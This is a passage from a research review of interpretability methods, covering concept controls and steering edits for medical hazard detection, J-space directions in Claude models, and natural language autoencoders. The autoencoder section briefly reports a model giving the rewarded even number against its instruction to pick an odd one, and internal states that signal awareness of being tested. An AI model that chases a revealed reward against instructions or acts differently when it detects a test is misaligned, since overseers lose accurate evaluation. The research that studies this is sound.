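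The built-in method was Steerling-8B's concept controls. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, then replaced those activations with fixed values. They applied three post-hoc methods to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and set its 20 most hazard-related features to the levels typical of correct detections.
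- They found the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most in how highly the model ranked words like "ambulance", and pushed its vectors towards those for detected hazards.
- They trained probes to recognise hazards, then made a similar push, with a *separator vector*, at the layer where the probes worked best.

The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases:

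| Model and edit | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts raised to a typical high level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at the "ambulance" layer, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, the same push, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
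| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept controls and the post-hoc edits were tested on different models, so the table can't show which approach is better in general. Taken at face value, the results show that the concept controls did more harm than good and that the best post-hoc edit left 76% of the misses uncorrected.

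The result for Steerling-8B is weak evidence about concept controls, because the model could hardly tell hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Basu and colleagues cite the base model release, which Guide Labs had not yet trained to act as an assistant. If a model flagged 36% of hazards at random, which is about Steerling's rate on the physician-written cases, running it a second time would "correct" 36% of its misses and "lose" 64% of its detections. Editing random concepts in Steerling gave similar rates, 31% and 62%.

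The paper also describes all 33,732 known concepts as medical ones, but by Guide Labs' own breakdown only about 2,700 of them are.

The paper's explanation for the failure is also doubtful. The paper reports that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 and infers that the concepts contribute almost nothing. But the remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 larger activations per case, and Guide Labs designed the model to use at most 32 known concepts at each position. Nearly all activations would therefore be close to zero even if the few active concepts largely determined the output.

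The autoencoder edit had no effect at all on Qwen, which may reflect a problem with this autoencoder rather than with the method. The researchers trained its 16,384 features on only 62,662 token vectors, and about 1,455 features were active per token, which is many for a tool meant to pick out a few. Passing a model's vectors through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes some answers even without an edit. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but whether it reached the model at all should be checked first.

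### Reading a fact and acting on it

The headline result is a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 points, the difference between the best probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen's output flagged. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random hazardous case a higher score than a random harmless one, not the percentage of hazards it detects, so this difference doesn't measure a gap in detection.

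The 45.1% detection rate is also too low. A program checked whether the model had flagged a hazard by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". The prompt had told the model that a care coordinator was asking, so it often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. A better program measured a detection rate of 72.9%, so about 40 of the 79 recorded misses were actually detections.

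Basu and colleagues reply that the same program scored the answers before and after each edit, so it didn't bias the measured effects. But it may have distorted the edits, because the researchers computed the separator vector from the difference between counted detections and counted misses. That difference could partly reflect wording, such as "your doctor" versus "the patient's provider".

The probe's success is also less impressive than it sounds. Its AUROC was already 96.4% at the first of the 28 layers, where a vector contains little beyond the words themselves. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazard cases, and 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%.

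Even with a better program, Qwen missed 27% of the hazards, and a probe could help catch some of them. The researchers suggest using one as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. Such an alarm only has to read the information, without changing whatever produces the answer as a correction would. At the layer with the best probe, the separator vector had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that distinguished hazardous from harmless cases. The difference between reported and missed hazards was therefore only partly a matter of how clearly the vector marked them as hazards.

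Because a built-in concept lies on the path to the model's output, changing it will change some output scores, but it may not change the model's decision. For example, strengthening a "drug interaction" concept may make words about drug interactions more likely without making the model more likely to recommend a call to the doctor.

### Unspoken words in a trained model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for explanations made after training. It describes a small set of directions in Claude models that are linked to words. Replacing one of these directions with another often changed the model's answer in the way one would expect from the words.

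To find the directions, they measured how a small change in a token's vector at some layer would affect the last layer's vectors, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. If h is a vector from the middle of the model and W is the table that the model uses to score its next token, then

scores = W J h,

apart from a rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that h generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. Each token in the vocabulary now has its own direction at each layer, and the *J-space* consists of the vectors that one can build by adding up a few of these directions with positive weights.

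One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" was among the top words, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's vectors. For example, if the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a vector (0.8, 0.1, 2) would become (0.1, 0.8, 2), with the third number unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

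Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8". Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests the model used "spider" before it computed the number.

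They also tested whether these directions matter more than others that represent the same idea. For 90 questions, they built a separate code for each unspoken step by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that implied it. They then split that code into a J-space part, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variation, and the rest:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the word's own J-space direction | 60% |
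| the J-space part of the separate code | 61% |
| the rest of the separate code | 28% |
| the rest, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

This structure meets the test that Gao and colleagues set for built-in methods, even though nobody built it into the model. It is part of the computation that produces the answer, and changing it changes the output.

Reading the J-space is much less useful for explaining grammar. In one test, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top J-space words. When they asked for the word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared there at three positions in the same passage. The model followed the grammar in both cases, so it may be using a grammatical category even when the label is missing. Suppressing much of the J-space also had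 little effect on how well Sonnet 4.5 judged whether sentences were grammatical.

A label can also be present without affecting the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name a famous author who wrote in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the same swap, although "Spanish" had been just as visible in the J-space.

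The J-space researchers acknowledge that their method treats the contents of the J-space as a loose collection of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are linked. This is another case of the binding problem, but in the explanation rather than the model.

### Turning a vector into sentences

Sentences can express such links. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of a model. One copy, the *verbalizer*, is trained to describe an activation vector in English. The other, the *reconstructor*, is trained to reproduce the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

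That reward alone doesn't require readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. They measured success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

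Editing a description of a model's internal vector can change what the model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its vector at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

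The inserted text had named a mouse, so the edit might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model was told to give an odd number, but its prompt also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description named no number, yet it made odd answers more common than a random edit did.

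The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Individual claims in the descriptions are less reliable. The descriptions often contained false statements about the text the model was reading, such as references to a historical source that did not appear in it. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than those about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

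Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal itself. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the vector, but not that it correctly describes what the vector does in the model. For example, suppose the verbalizer could recover the model's input and give it word for word as the description. The reconstructor, which consists of the same model's early layers, could probably rebuild the vector very well from that text, but the description would contain nothing about what the model had computed from it.

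They also read the reward experiment more cautiously. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They think the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

Later work has tested how training affects the descriptions:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead found that the standard method added more unsupported details as its descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Their models were from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, which may explain the difference. They slowed the growth of such details by training descriptions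 to distinguish whole distributions of possible vectors.
- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used practical tests, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but longer training could lower some of them.
- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the vector and grounded in it. Even this standard leaves open whether the model goes on to use what the claim describes.

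A test of binding would also be useful. If a passage says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, one could swap the two jobs in the description, add the resulting difference to the model's vector, and ask the model what Greg does. If the answer changed to "physicist", the description would have captured a link that the model uses.

### Do human categories fit?

All these methods describe a model in categories that people chose, whether four aspects of a meal, thousands of named concepts or the words of English. If the model's own distinctions don't match those categories, a built-in structure may force the model to use categories that fit it poorly, while an explanation made after training may replace an unfamiliar distinction with the nearest familiar one.

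Some evidence supports this worry. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, and most of the autoencoder features outside it were low-level syntactic or bookkeeping features. NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Giving an internal state a familiar name can also hide other explanations that fit the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions more often mentioned being tested when Claude was in a test, and did so less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

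Interventions offer a partial answer, because predictions based on a badly chosen category should fail. When McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from one noun to another inside GPT-OSS, the new sentence usually followed English grammar, which would be surprising if the model had nothing like an adjective's role. When two categories usually occur together, a researcher needs a case where only one is present. For example, a genuine request in an artificial-looking format would help distinguish between the two accounts of Claude's behaviour in tests.

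Another reply is to let the model form its own categories, as Steerling-8B does with its discovered concepts. People then have to work out what those categories mean, so the built-in design relies on post-hoc labelling.

An incomplete set of categories can still be useful if researchers measure what it leaves out. *MCCE* (2024) does this with the restaurant reviews, on models including Llama-3. It hides one or two of the four aspects from each explainer and measures how the error changes.

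When an intervention on a category fails, it can be hard to tell whether the category was poorly chosen or the method failed to find the model's representation of it. In one J-space experiment, researchers swapped the model's representations of countries, months, animals or number words in prompts that asked for related facts. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of three may not line up with the direction for the word "three". One could test the second possibility by averaging the model's vectors over many prompts that imply three without naming it, doing the same for four, and swapping those averages instead.
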